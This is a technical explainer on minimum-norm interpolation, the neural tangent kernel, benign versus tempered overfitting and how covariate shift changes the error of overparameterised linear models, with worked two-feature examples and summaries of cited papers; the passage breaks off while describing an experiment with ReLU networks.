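# Does the kernel behind minimum-norm interpolation predict how overparameterised networks extrapolate?

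## What are minimum-norm interpolation, its kernel and extrapolation?

In machine learning, interpolation means that a model's output equals the recorded label, including any noise, at every training input. This is easy for an overparameterised model, which has more adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights) than training examples. Many neural networks are overparameterised. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) starts from an experiment in which standard networks fitted even random labels perfectly.

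An overparameterised model can fit its data exactly in infinitely many ways, and these fits can give very different predictions for inputs outside the data. Minimum-norm interpolation chooses the exact fit with the smallest weights. For some simple models, ordinary training reaches this fit by default. A function of two inputs, called the kernel, then determines the model's predictions everywhere, including its extrapolations, which are predictions for inputs unlike any in the training set.

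### Why the data do not settle the fit

The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each of the d numbers in an input x by a weight and adds the results to give the prediction w·x. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n training inputs, and y the vector of their labels. The weights w fit the data exactly if Xw = y, which is n equations in d unknowns. When d exceeds n and the rows of X are independent, the solutions form a flat space of dimension d − n, because adding any vector v with Xv = 0 to a solution changes no training prediction. *Fit without fear* (2021), a survey of the mathematics of interpolation, concludes from this that the training data alone cannot explain why one exact fit predicts well and another badly. Most linear functions that fit the data predict badly elsewhere.

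An example with two features shows the problem. Suppose the second feature is always twice the first in the training data, so every input has the form (x1, 2·x1), and the label is x1. Weights (w1, w2) fit every training point as long as w1 + 2·w2 = 1. The true rule, (1, 0), satisfies this equation, as do (0, 0.5) and (3, −1). On the input (1, −2), which breaks the pattern, these three sets of weights predict 1, −1 and 5 respectively. In fact, for any number, there are weights that fit the training data exactly and predict that number on this input. Collecting more data of the same form doesn't help, because each new point gives the same equation.

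The smallest weights that satisfy the equation are (0.2, 0.4). Their length, the square root of the sum of their squares, is about 0.45, compared with 1 for the true rule. These weights fit every training point and predict 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 at (1, −2).

### The formula, and why gradient descent reaches it

Any weight vector splits into two perpendicular pieces, w = Xᵀa + v. The piece Xᵀa is a combination of the training inputs, so it lies in their span, and the piece v satisfies Xv = 0. Only Xᵀa affects the training predictions, yet both pieces add to the length, since ‖w‖² = ‖Xᵀa‖² + ‖v‖². The shortest exact fit therefore has v = 0. Putting w = Xᵀa into Xw = y gives XXᵀa = y, and hence

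w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

XXᵀ has an inverse when the training inputs are linearly independent, as they usually are when d > n. Otherwise a generalised inverse, the pseudo-inverse, takes its place. The two-feature example needs the pseudo-inverse once there are two training points, because all the inputs lie on one line. With the single point (1, 2) and label 1, the ordinary inverse works. XXᵀ is 5, so the weights are (1, 2)/5 = (0.2, 0.4). Adding more points on the line doesn't change these weights.

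Gradient descent, the basic training method, changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the training error. Hastie and colleagues give a short proof that on squared error it ends at the minimum-norm fit. Each step adds t·Xᵀ(y − Xw) to the weights, where t is the step size. This increment is a combination of the training inputs, whatever the errors y − Xw are, so weights that start at zero stay in the span of those inputs. If t is at most one over the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, the steps converge to an exact fit, and the only exact fit in the span is the minimum-norm one. In the example, with the point (1, 2) and t = 0.1, the weights go from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.2), (0.15, 0.3) and (0.175, 0.35), and approach (0.2, 0.4). They are always a multiple of (1, 2). The training objective contains no penalty on large weights, so the preference for the minimum-norm fit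 comes from the training procedure, which is called an implicit bias.

The result depends on where training starts. Starting weights of (0.8, −0.4) are perpendicular to (1, 2), so they predict zero at every training point, as zero weights do. Gradient descent therefore adds the same (0.2, 0.4) as before and stops at (1, 0), which happens to be the true rule. In general, gradient descent minimises the distance from the starting weights, which equals the norm of the final weights only when the start is zero.

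The fit that training selects also depends on the optimiser. In various regimes, Adam and SignSGD, which rescale the step for each weight separately, select the fit whose largest weight is as small as possible (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*). In the example, that fit is (1/3, 1/3), and it predicts −1/3 at (1, −2). Minimising the sum of the absolute weights would instead give (0, 0.5) and a prediction of −1. "The minimum-norm fit" is therefore ambiguous unless the norm is specified. From here on, the norm is the ordinary Euclidean length unless a kernel supplies another.

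A small norm doesn't guarantee good prediction, even on inputs similar to the training data. When the labels are noisy, prediction depends heavily on the covariance of the data. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (2019) gives the condition for good prediction in terms of effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that share the variance in the tail of the covariance spectrum.

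### From inner products to kernels

Substitute the weight formula into the prediction, and the inputs appear only through their inner products with one another:

f(x) = xᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

A kernel method keeps this expression and swaps the inner product for some other measure of similarity K(x, x'). Liang and Rakhlin (2018), in *Just Interpolate*, study the resulting predictor,

f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y,

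where K(X, X) is the table of similarities among the training inputs and K(x, X) is the row of similarities between the new input and each of them. The product K(X, X)⁻¹y gives every training point a coefficient, with a correction for points that resemble each other. The prediction at x is the sum of those coefficients, each multiplied by the similarity of its training point to x. Nothing else about x enters. A Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x'‖²), falls to zero with distance, so its predictions fade to zero far from the data. The linear kernel x·x' has no such limit. Both can pass through the same training points.

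This predictor is also a minimum-norm interpolator, but the norm is now that of the function. Each kernel has an associated space of functions (its reproducing kernel Hilbert space) with its own norm. A function of the form Σᵢ αᵢK(xᵢ, x) has squared norm αᵀK(X, X)α, which equals yᵀK(X, X)⁻¹y for the interpolator. With the linear kernel, the squared norm is the squared length of the weights. With kernels such as the Gaussian, the norm measures roughness, and *Fit without fear* treats the minimum-norm rule as a form of Occam's razor that selects the smoothest function that agrees with the data.

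The same survey describes a case in which minimising the norm of the weights also minimises the norm of the function, in the limit of infinite width. A random Fourier features model is a network with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. As the number of features grows, the fit whose output weights have the smallest norm converges to the minimum-norm interpolator of the Gaussian kernel. Adding parameters to this model makes the fitted function smoother.

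The two-feature example shows how much the choice of kernel matters. Multiply the second feature by a constant s before training, as a change of units would. The kernel becomes x1·x1' + s²·x2·x2', and the prediction at the original input (1, −2) becomes (1 − 4s²)/(1 + 4s²). This is −0.6 for s = 1 and 0 for s = 0.5, and it approaches 1, the right answer, as s shrinks towards zero. All these kernels fit the training points perfectly. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) describes the general pattern that gradient descent favours features that are large on the data, because a small weight on them has a large effect on the output.

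### The neural tangent kernel

A neural network passes its input through layers, each of which takes weighted sums and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. The weights of one layer multiply those of the next, so the output is not linear in the weights. Close to the starting weights w₀, however, a smooth network is approximately linear in them:

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x)·(w − w₀).

Here ∇f(w₀, x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. It has one entry per weight, which records how fast the output at x changes when that weight changes. The approximation is still nonlinear in x. But it is a linear model in w, with the gradient playing the part of the input features, and the argument above carries over whole. The kernel is the inner product of two gradients,

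K(x, x') = ∇f(w, x)·∇f(w, x').

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced this kernel, usually called the NTK. If gradient descent takes one small step to correct the output at x', K(x, x') determines how much the output at x also changes.

Unlike the kernels above, this one depends on the network's current weights. For a two-layer linear network with first-layer matrix W₁ and output weight vector w₂, the kernel is (W₁x)·(W₁x') + ‖w₂‖²·(x·x'), a special case of a formula in *From Lazy to Rich* (2024). Training that changes W₁ therefore changes which inputs count as similar. The empirical NTK is the kernel of a finite network at one moment in its training.

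Jacot and colleagues proved that the dependence disappears as the hidden layers grow infinitely wide, with the weights suitably scaled. In this limit, the kernel at a random start converges to a fixed function, which depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights. For squared error, the kernel also stays at that function throughout training.

This happens because the output curves less as a function of the weights as the network gets wider. *Fit without fear* derives the result for a two-layer network with m hidden units. Every unit contributes to the gradient, and the total does not shrink as m grows. Each second derivative involves only one unit, so the second derivatives do not accumulate in this way, and their overall size falls like 1/√m. A very wide network can therefore fit its labels before the linear approximation fails. Applying a nonlinearity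 to the final output, or including a single narrow layer in the middle, destroys the effect at any width.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, checked the kernel's stability on networks with three hidden layers, which they trained on 128 images of handwritten digits. After 131,072 steps of gradient descent the relative change in the kernel was smaller the wider the network, and it fell nearly in proportion to width. They also derived what a linearised network predicts once training on squared error is complete:

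f(x) = K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹f₀(X)].

The leading term is the kernel interpolator. The bracket is what remains after training of f₀, the function the network computed before training. People often drop the bracket, but it can matter a good deal away from the data. For example, with the earlier start at (0.8, −0.4), the kernel term at the input (1, −2) is −0.6 and the initial output there is 1.6. The initial outputs on the training points are zero, so the trained model predicts −0.6 + 1.6 = 1. For infinitely wide networks, the leading term is the average prediction over random starts, and the predictions of individual networks scatter around it.

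### Kernel regime and feature learning

Training in which the NTK hardly changes is said to be in the kernel regime, or lazy. Width is one route into it, but Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argue that the underlying cause is scale. Suppose a model's output is zero at the start, and multiply that output by a large number α. The weights now need to move only about 1/α as far to fit the labels, and over so short a distance the gradients barely change. For squared error their criterion compares three quantities at the start of training. Training is lazy when

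(distance from the output to the labels) × (size of the second derivative) ÷ (size of the first derivative)²

is much less than one. Almost any model with adjustable parameters can meet this condition, however few parameters it has.

Early evidence was mixed on whether practical networks meet this condition. Lee and colleagues found that real networks of practical size, including a wide residual network, closely tracked their linearised versions. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks for image recognition performed worse when pushed into the lazy regime, to the point of doing no better than some classical linear methods. These findings are compatible, because a network set up to be lazy behaves as the kernel predicts, but a network that people would choose for its accuracy may be set up differently.

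The alternative to lazy training is feature learning, also called the rich regime, in which the network's hidden representations (the values its internal units take for a given input) change to suit the task, and the kernel changes with them. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, places the two regimes at the ends of a single scale, which measures how far the hidden representations move during training. This is the only free choice left if a wide network is to train stably with every layer contributing. At the lazy end, the total movement does not grow with width, so each unit's share of it vanishes in a very wide network. At the rich end, the total movement grows with the square root of the width, and every unit changes noticeably. Infinite width alone therefore does not put a network in the kernel regime. At finite width, the transition between the two regimes is smooth.

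Lavie and colleagues report that networks in practice often operate far from the lazy limit, and that their kernel moves towards the function to be learned. In the two-feature example, the prediction at (1, −2) would rise from −0.6 towards 1 if the kernel came to favour the first feature during training, and fall towards −1 if it came to favour the second.

### Three kinds of shift

Most theory of generalisation concerns new inputs from the same distribution as the training data, but a deployed model often receives inputs from a different distribution. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the rule that links inputs to labels stays the same. Covariate shift includes three situations that place very different demands on a model.

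When a shift **reweights familiar inputs**, the test set contains the same sorts of input as the training set, but in different proportions. For example, a model trained mostly on young patients may be used in a clinic where most patients are old. The training data include examples similar to every test input, though perhaps only a few for some. In the two-feature example this shift is harmless, because all exact linear fits agree wherever the second feature is twice the first. With noisy labels it can increase test error, because inputs where the fit is poor may become common.

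**Inputs beyond the training range.** If x1 runs from −1 to 1 in training and the test point is (10, 20), every exact linear fit correctly predicts 10. This is because the fit is restricted to linear functions. A Gaussian kernel fitted to the same points would predict almost exactly zero.

The input (1, −2) is an **unseen combination of familiar parts**. In training, the first feature takes the value 1 and the second takes the value −2, but never in the same input. An image classifier has the same problem if all its training cows stand on grass and a test cow stands on sand. At (1, −2), even the linear fits can disagree by any amount.

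Extrapolation means prediction outside the support of the training distribution, which is the region training inputs can come from. The points (10, 20) and (1, −2) both lie outside this region, while a test set that only reweights the training distribution stays within it.

At (1, −2) the true rule gives 1 and the minimum-norm fit gives −0.6. The training data don't determine the output at this point, so it depends on which norm is minimised. For a linear model that starts from zero, anyone who knows the kernel can compute the output before training begins. The same holds for a network that stays in the kernel regime, except for the contribution of its random initialisation. Training a deep network that learns features also selects one exact fit out of infinitely many. According to Scheidegger (2026), in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, the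 bias of a finite nonlinear network depends on its architecture, data, optimiser, initialisation and training protocol. A kernel captures some of these and may miss others. When the training data don't determine a deep network's output at an input, does the norm defined by its kernel determine it?

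## When does fitting noisy data exactly do no harm?

Most real labels contain noise, and an interpolator reproduces that noise at every training point. Suppose the labels follow a linear rule, y = x·θ + ε, where θ is the vector of true weights and ε is random noise with variance σ². The excess error of a fit is its expected squared error on new inputs minus that of the true weights. Overfitting is benign if the interpolator's excess error goes to zero as the training set grows.

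The excess error of the minimum-norm fit has two parts. The bias is the error that would remain if the labels had no noise, and the variance is the error from fitting the noise. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler worked out which data distributions make both parts small.

### Signal directions and the tail

The answer depends on the covariance matrix of the inputs. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the inputs along one of them. Sort the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and cut the list after the first k. Call the first k directions the signal and the rest the tail. Let s be the sum of the tail eigenvalues and q the sum of their squares. The two effective ranks are

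rₖ = s/λₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = s²/q.

Both rₖ and Rₖ measure how many directions share the tail's variance. If the tail has m equal eigenvalues, both are m, and if one eigenvalue is much larger than the sum of the others, both are close to 1. In between, they can differ a lot. A tail with one eigenvalue of 1 and 10,000 eigenvalues of 0.01 has an rₖ of 101 and an Rₖ of about 5,100.

The theorem places the cut at the smallest k for which rₖ is at least bn, where n is the number of training examples and b is a constant greater than 1. The variance is then within a constant factor of

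σ²(k/n + n/Rₖ).

If there is no such cut below a certain fraction of n, the excess error is at least a constant times σ². With the inputs scaled so that the largest eigenvalue is 1, overfitting is benign when three ratios go to zero as n grows:

- r₀/n, which compares the total variance of the inputs with the sample size
- k/n, which is small when there are few signal directions
- n/Rₖ, which is small when the tail has many more directions than there are training examples.

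The last two conditions are also necessary, and the first is necessary up to a logarithm.

### Where the noise goes

The minimum-norm weights are Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, so everything depends on XXᵀ, the table of inner products between training inputs. Split each input into its signal part and its tail part, and XXᵀ becomes the sum of two tables, one for each part. In the tail table, the inner product of an input with itself is about s. The inner product of two different inputs averages zero, with a typical size of √q. The ratio of √q to s is 1/√Rₖ, so when the effective rank is large compared with n, the tail table is close to s times the identity matrix I. Writing X₁ for the signal part of the data, the weights on the signal directions are then approximately

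X₁ᵀ(X₁X₁ᵀ + sI)⁻¹y.

This is the formula for ridge regression, which minimises the squared training error plus a penalty of s times the squared length of the weights. The tail acts as this penalty, even though minimum-norm interpolation doesn't include one explicitly.

Ridge regression leaves residuals on its training labels, and if the signal is strong these are mostly noise. The tail weights fit these residuals exactly, because the tail part of each training input has a large inner product with itself. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* that when the dimension is much larger than n, a new input is very likely to be nearly orthogonal to the space that the training inputs span, so the fitted noise barely affects the prediction.

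The same picture gives the size of the remaining effect. Each training point's noise enters the tail weights with a coefficient of about ε/s. At a new input, this coefficient multiplies an inner product with variance q. The n contributions together have variance nσ²q/s², which is σ²n/Rₖ. The other term, σ²k/n, is the usual variance from estimating k weights from n noisy labels.

### A worked example

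Two example cases both have n = 1,000 training examples and k = 10 signal directions, each with variance 1. Every tail direction has variance 0.0001, and the cases differ only in their number of tail directions.

| | 100,000 tail directions | 2,000 tail directions |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in penalty, s | 10 | 0.2 |
| Shrinkage of the signal weights | about 1% | about 0.02% |
| k/n | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| n/Rₖ | 0.01 | 0.5 |
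| Variance term | 0.02σ² | 0.51σ² |

In the ridge formula, the data term for each signal direction is about n × 1 = 1,000, so a penalty of 10 shrinks the fitted weight by a factor of 1,000/1,010. The longer tail slightly reduces accuracy on the signal and removes most of the harm from the noise.

These figures omit the theorem's constants, which matter when the tail is short. For Gaussian inputs and a tail of m equal directions with no signal, the exact expected variance is σ²n/(m − n − 1). This is 0.0101σ² for 100,000 directions, almost the same as the estimate, but about 1.0σ² for 2,000, twice the estimate. Increasing the variance of each of the 2,000 directions to 0.005 would bring the built-in penalty back to 10, but Rₖ would still be 2,000 and the expected variance would not fall.

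The number of parameters affects this calculation only through the number of directions in which the features vary, so extra parameters make overfitting more benign only when they add new directions. For example, duplicating every input feature doubles the number of weights but leaves the number of nonzero covariance eigenvalues unchanged. The kernel doubles everywhere, and this factor cancels out of K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹y, so every prediction stays the same.

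### Adding to the built-in penalty, or subtracting from it

Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, extended the theory to fits with an explicit ridge penalty ρ. The explicit penalty simply adds to the built-in one. Up to constants, the variance is σ²(k/n + nq/(ρ + s)²), and the bias is

((ρ + s)/n)² × (sum over signal directions of θᵢ²/λᵢ) + (sum over tail directions of λᵢθᵢ²).

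The last sum is the tail's whole contribution to the true rule, and all of it becomes error. Benign overfitting therefore requires both a long tail and a true rule that depends very little on the tail directions, because the fit recovers almost none of that dependence.

The built-in penalty can be too large, so the best explicit penalty is sometimes negative. In the example with 100,000 tail directions, setting ρ = −5 halves the shrinkage of the signal to about 0.5% but raises the tail's share of the variance from 0.01σ² to 0.04σ². By these formulas, the change reduces the total error only if the squared length of the true signal weights is more than about 400 times σ². In contrast, when the spectrum decays exponentially, the tail is too weak at every cut to provide a penalty of its own, so the fit needs a positive explicit penalty, although a tiny one can be enough.

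All of this applies only to the Euclidean norm. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* generalises the conditions of Bartlett's theorem to a family of other norms. It also shows that for some norms, including the sum of absolute weights, Gaussian and non-Gaussian data can behave very differently. The covariance eigenvalues may therefore not be enough to tell whether a model trained with a different optimiser overfits benignly.

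### Kernels in a fixed number of dimensions

Few spectra are benign if the covariance stays fixed while the data grow. Among eigenvalues of the form k^(−α) × ln(k + 1)^(−β), only those with α = 1 and β > 1 are benign under Bartlett's theorem, so they must fall just fast enough to have a finite sum. The conditions are much easier to meet when the dimension is finite and grows faster than n. Even exponentially decaying eigenvalues become benign if every coordinate has a little independent noise added, as long as the total variance of that noise is small compared with n but not exponentially small.

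A kernel on inputs of fixed dimension belongs to the first, difficult case. It is a linear model with infinitely many features, and the kernel and the input distribution together determine the eigenvalues. The NTK of an infinitely wide network is such a kernel, even though the network has infinitely many parameters. The theorem doesn't cover the NTK directly, because the proof requires independent feature components, and the NTK's are not independent. Most results from other methods indicate that fitting noisy data exactly does harm for kernels in fixed dimension.

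In *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon*, Rakhlin and Zhai (2018) studied minimum-norm interpolation with the Laplace kernel, exp(−c‖x − x'‖). They proved that in odd dimensions the interpolator's excess error stays above a positive constant, however many examples there are. A larger c makes the kernel narrower, but no choice of c avoids this error, even one made after looking at the data.

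Their proof treats two cases, depending on how the kernel's width compares with the gap between neighbouring training points, which is typically about n^(−1/d) in d dimensions. If the kernel is not much narrower than the gap, the fit is so smooth that a wrong value at a training point spoils the predictions in a neighbourhood about as wide as the gap. The n neighbourhoods together fill a constant fraction of the space. If the kernel is much narrower than the gap, a wrong value affects only predictions very close to it, but the fit falls towards zero between training points and so still misses the true function.

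Training might reach only a fairly small norm instead of the smallest one, but fitting the noise can still do harm. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* that any interpolator whose norm is within a fixed factor of the minimum keeps a positive excess error as the data grow. Their norm measures smoothness by the size of a function's derivatives up to some order, and the result holds for a limited range of orders that depends on the dimension.

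Some interpolators overfit benignly in fixed dimension. One predicts a weighted average of all the labels, with weights inversely proportional to distance raised to a power β. *Beyond Benign Overfitting in Nadaraya-Watson Interpolators* (2025) reports that it is benign when β equals the dimension. When β is larger, each prediction depends in effect on a fixed number of nearest neighbours, so the prediction is wrong whenever all of those neighbours have wrong labels. The obstacle in the Laplace case is therefore the preference for a small norm under that kernel, not the low dimension alone.

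In high dimension, a kernel's own nonlinearity can supply the missing penalty. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) explains this for kernels of the form h(x·x'/d) when n and d are of similar size. If h(t) = t + t³ and x·x/d = 1, an input's similarity to itself is 2, and the cubic term contributes 1 of that. For two independent inputs in 10,000 dimensions, x·x'/d is typically about 0.01, and its cube is about a millionth. The cubic term therefore adds a ridge penalty of 1 on the training set and almost vanishes at new inputs. The same effect limits the kernel to recovering the linear part of the true function when n is proportional to d, and a quadratic approximation when n is proportional to d².

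### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

A fit that is not benign can still be useful. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) divides learning methods into three classes by their test error as the amount of training data grows without limit. Benign methods approach the best possible error. Tempered methods settle at a finite error above it. The error of catastrophic methods grows without bound in regression, or reaches the level of random guessing in classification.

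Mallinar et al. (2022) found that, for kernel regression on noisy labels, the decay of the kernel's eigenvalues determines whether overfitting is benign, tempered or catastrophic. If the eigenvalues fall as i^(−α) with α > 1, the test error tends to ασ², where σ² is the variance of the label noise. Overfitting is then tempered, with an excess error of (α − 1)σ². Eigenvalues that fall much faster, such as those of the Gaussian kernel, give catastrophic overfitting. A positive ridge penalty makes the fit benign in either case. The derivation uses an approximate formula from statistical physics and treats the kernel's features as Gaussian, but simulations agreed with it closely.

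The Laplace kernel and the NTK of a fully connected network with ReLU units (which output the larger of their input and zero) both have α = 1 + 1/d, where d is the dimension of the surface on which the data lie. Their excess error is therefore about σ²/d, which is a tenth of the noise variance when d = 10. Neither more data nor more width removes this error. When d is large, the overfitting is close to benign.

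Mallinar and colleagues then tested trained networks. They flipped a fraction of the labels in a set of animal and vehicle images, trained a wide residual network until it fitted all the labels, and measured its error on clean test labels. As the training set grew, the error settled at a nonzero level that rose with the fraction of flipped labels. The same happened with ten classes. A small fully connected network failed even when the inputs came from a sphere in ten dimensions and the correct label was always 1.

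Networks trained with early stopping did much better. On images of the digits 0 and 1, their test error approached zero as the amount of data grew, despite the flipped labels. In a regression task, the test error of a single network first fell almost to the best possible level, then rose again once the training error dropped below the noise variance, the point at which a model has to start fitting noise.

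The kernel theory thus correctly predicts that these networks overfit in a tempered way, but this is weak evidence that a kernel governs them, because copying the label of the nearest training point and joining the points with straight lines are also tempered. The size of the effect is more informative. In the classification experiments, test error roughly equalled the fraction of flipped labels, as it would for the nearest-point rule. The kernel result concerns squared error, where the excess is usually only a fraction of the noise variance, and it doesn't explain this relation.

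### Results for nonlinear networks

In most theorems about networks, whether overfitting is benign depends mainly on the input dimension. Karhadkar and colleagues describe an earlier result for two-layer networks trained on data with a single true label, some copies of which had been flipped. Overfitting was benign when the input dimension exceeded about n² log n, where n is the number of training examples, and only tempered in one dimension. For 1,000 examples, n² log n is about 7 million. A CIFAR-10 image, the kind used in the animals-and-vehicles experiment, has only 3,072 numbers, and the standard training set has 50,000 images. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024) say in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* that interpolating networks fail to overfit benignly because their input dimension is low. The residual network has tens of millions of parameters, far more than it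 has examples, but this doesn't make its overfitting benign.

For deeper networks, *Deep lifts* (2026) gives an upper bound on the error when an adversary has corrupted a fraction ε of the labels. As the data grow, the bound levels off at roughly the network's width times ε, which fits the tempered pattern. The actual error could be smaller, and the bound is uninformative for very wide networks because it grows with width.

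*Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization* (Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) gives the clearest exception. It proves that finite two-layer ReLU networks can overfit benignly on inputs spread evenly over a sphere of fixed dimension, if training starts from specially chosen weights. A few hidden units start with ordinary Gaussian weights. Each of the others responds at first only to inputs in a tiny patch of the sphere, and the patches shrink as n grows.

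The network's NTK is then the sum of a broad kernel and a very narrow one. When the training points are farther apart than the narrow kernel's width, that kernel affects only the similarity of each point to itself, so it acts as a ridge penalty on the broad kernel. The trained network is therefore a smooth ridge fit plus a thin spike at each training point that fits the noise. This avoids the Laplace kernel's problem of having to use one width for both the smooth fit and the spikes. In a numerical check of the kernel in three dimensions, the average excess error fell from 0.143σ² with 250 examples to 0.0055σ² with 4,000.

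For this guarantee, the training time grows roughly as n³, and the proof requires a width that grows at least as fast as n⁸ when the error bound shrinks at its best rate. The network also stays in the kernel regime throughout. An ordinary network doesn't start with such localised units, so it would have to form them during training. Park and colleagues leave open whether training could do this.

Every condition in this theory, for both linear models and kernels, concerns the source distribution, from which the training and test inputs are both drawn. The effective ranks depend only on its covariance. In the worked example, the fitted noise remains in the weights of 100,000 tail directions after training. It is harmless because new inputs have a variance of only 0.0001 along each of these directions. The noise would affect predictions on a target distribution with more variance there.

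## What does the linear theory predict when the test inputs shift?

Training on source data fixes a model's weights, and a later shift in the inputs can't change them. A shift does change how much each error in the weights costs. Let w be the minimum-norm fit, θ the true weights and Σ the covariance matrix of the target inputs. The excess error on the target distribution is

(w − θ)ᵀΣ(w − θ).

The source distribution affects this expression only through w, and the target distribution only through Σ.

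*Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, by Mallinar and colleagues, studies shifts that change the eigenvalues of the input covariance but keep its eigenvectors. If the inputs have variance λᵢ along direction i on the source and μᵢ on the target, the excess error on the target is the sum of μᵢ(wᵢ − θᵢ)² over all directions, where wᵢ − θᵢ is the fit's error along direction i. Each direction therefore contributes μᵢ/λᵢ times what it contributed on the source. For example, a direction with three times as much variance on the target contributes three times as much excess error.

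Averaging over the label noise splits this error into a bias and a variance, as on the source. If the rule linking inputs to labels also changed, there would be a further error that depends on the gap between the old and new true weights, and more source data could not remove it. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026) argues that changes of this kind deserve at least as much study as covariate shift. With the rule held fixed, and a source tail of high enough effective rank, the variance is within a constant factor of

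σ²[(1/n) × (sum over signal directions of μᵢ/λᵢ) + (n/s²) × (sum over tail directions of μᵢλᵢ)],

where s is again the sum of the source's tail eigenvalues. Without a shift, this reduces to the earlier σ²(k/n + n/Rₖ).

### Shifts that help and shifts that hurt

Suppose the shift multiplies the variance of every signal direction by α and of every tail direction by β. The variance term becomes

σ²(α·k/n + β·n/Rₖ).

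Mallinar and colleagues call a shift beneficial if the excess error is lower on the target than on the source, and malignant if it is higher. Their classification uses only the variance term. A shift is beneficial if α and β are both below 1 and malignant if both are above 1. If one is above 1 and the other below, the outcome depends on the length of the tail.

This example uses α = 2, β = 0.1, 1,000 training examples and 10 signal directions. As in the earlier worked example, the source variance is 1 in each signal direction and 0.0001 in each tail direction.

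| | 2,000 tail directions | 1,000,000 tail directions |
|---|---|---|
| k/n | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| n/Rₖ | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Variance term on the source | 0.51σ² | 0.011σ² |
| Variance term on the target | 0.07σ² | 0.0201σ² |
| Change | −0.44σ² | +0.0091σ² |
| Total variance of the inputs, source to target | 10.2 to 20.02 | 110 to 30 |

With the short tail, most of the test error comes from noise in the tail weights, and the shift cuts that contribution by 90%. With the long tail, that noise added little test error even before the shift, so the shift's main effect is to double the test error caused by errors in the signal weights.

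In both cases, the total variance of the inputs and the test error change in opposite directions. The variance nearly doubles when the shift helps and falls by almost three quarters when the shift hurts. Mallinar and colleagues contrast this with an earlier result, for dimension and sample size growing at the same rate, in which a target distribution with more total variance is always worse.

The change in error equals α − 1 times the error from the signal weights, plus β − 1 times the error from the tail weights. For α = 2 and β = 0.1, the predicted effect of the shift changes from beneficial to malignant at Rₖ = 90,000. Mallinar and colleagues call the model mildly overparameterised below this point and severely overparameterised above it. The true switching point could be some way from 90,000, because the two error terms are known only up to constants. It also depends on α and β, so the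 same model can be mildly overparameterised for one shift and severely overparameterised for another. In simulations with these values of α and β, 60 training examples and 10 signal directions, the shift changed from beneficial to malignant as the dimension grew.

In the table, the shift is malignant for the model with the long tail, but that model's error on the target is less than a third of the other's, so a malignant shift doesn't imply a large error. A long tail also protects against a rise in tail variance. If the shift multiplies that variance by 100, the tail's term becomes 0.1σ² with 1,000,000 tail directions and 50σ² with 2,000. A long tail doesn't protect against a rise in signal variance, because α multiplies k/n, which doesn't depend on the tail. Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found a similar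 benefit of size in networks with a random first layer.

### Blurred and noisy photographs

Photographs violate two assumptions of the theorem, because corrupting them changes the eigenvectors of the covariance as well as its eigenvalues, and no linear rule generates their labels. Mallinar and colleagues nevertheless tested the theory on pictures of dogs and trucks from CIFAR-10. They turned each picture into a list of 3,072 numbers, fitted the minimum-norm interpolator to 500, 1,000 or 2,000 pictures, and tested it on corrupted pictures from a companion data set, CIFAR-10C.

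Blurring lowers the variance of the images, while added pixel noise raises the variance in the tail, so the theory predicts that blur will help and noise will hurt. Both predictions were correct, and the interpolator classified blurred images more accurately than clean ones. With 2,000 training images and no flipped labels, its excess classification error at medium corruption was 0.30 on blurred images and 0.47 on noisy ones, where random guessing gives about 0.5. With 500 training images, the errors were 0.25 and 0.31 respectively.

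More data made the interpolator worse on both corruptions. The dimension stayed at 3,072, so 2,000 images left fewer tail directions per training example to absorb whatever a linear rule couldn't explain.

They also applied both filters to the same images, which lowered the largest eigenvalues and raised the smallest. The theory predicts that this combination helps under severe overparameterisation and hurts under mild overparameterisation, and it did. (The paper's main text pairs 500 images with the mild regime and 2,000 with the severe one, but its definition implies the reverse.) Adding noise to the 200 highest-variance directions of the blurred images changed the eigenvalues in the opposite way, and the results again matched the theory. The theory therefore correctly predicts the direction of the effect for linear interpolators even where its assumptions fail.

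### Networks resemble the interpolator only in high dimension

Mallinar and colleagues ran the same kind of test on ReLU networks with three hidden layers. They drew 200 training inputs from a Gaussian in 20 or 2,000 dimensions, generated noisy labels from a linear rule, and trained each network until it fitted the labels almost exactly. The eigenvalues of the source covariance were 1/(i × ln(i + 1)³). One target used the fourth power of the logarithm instead of the third, which raises the variance in the first direction from about 3.0 to 4.3 and lowers it in all others. The other target used the second power, which has the opposite effect.

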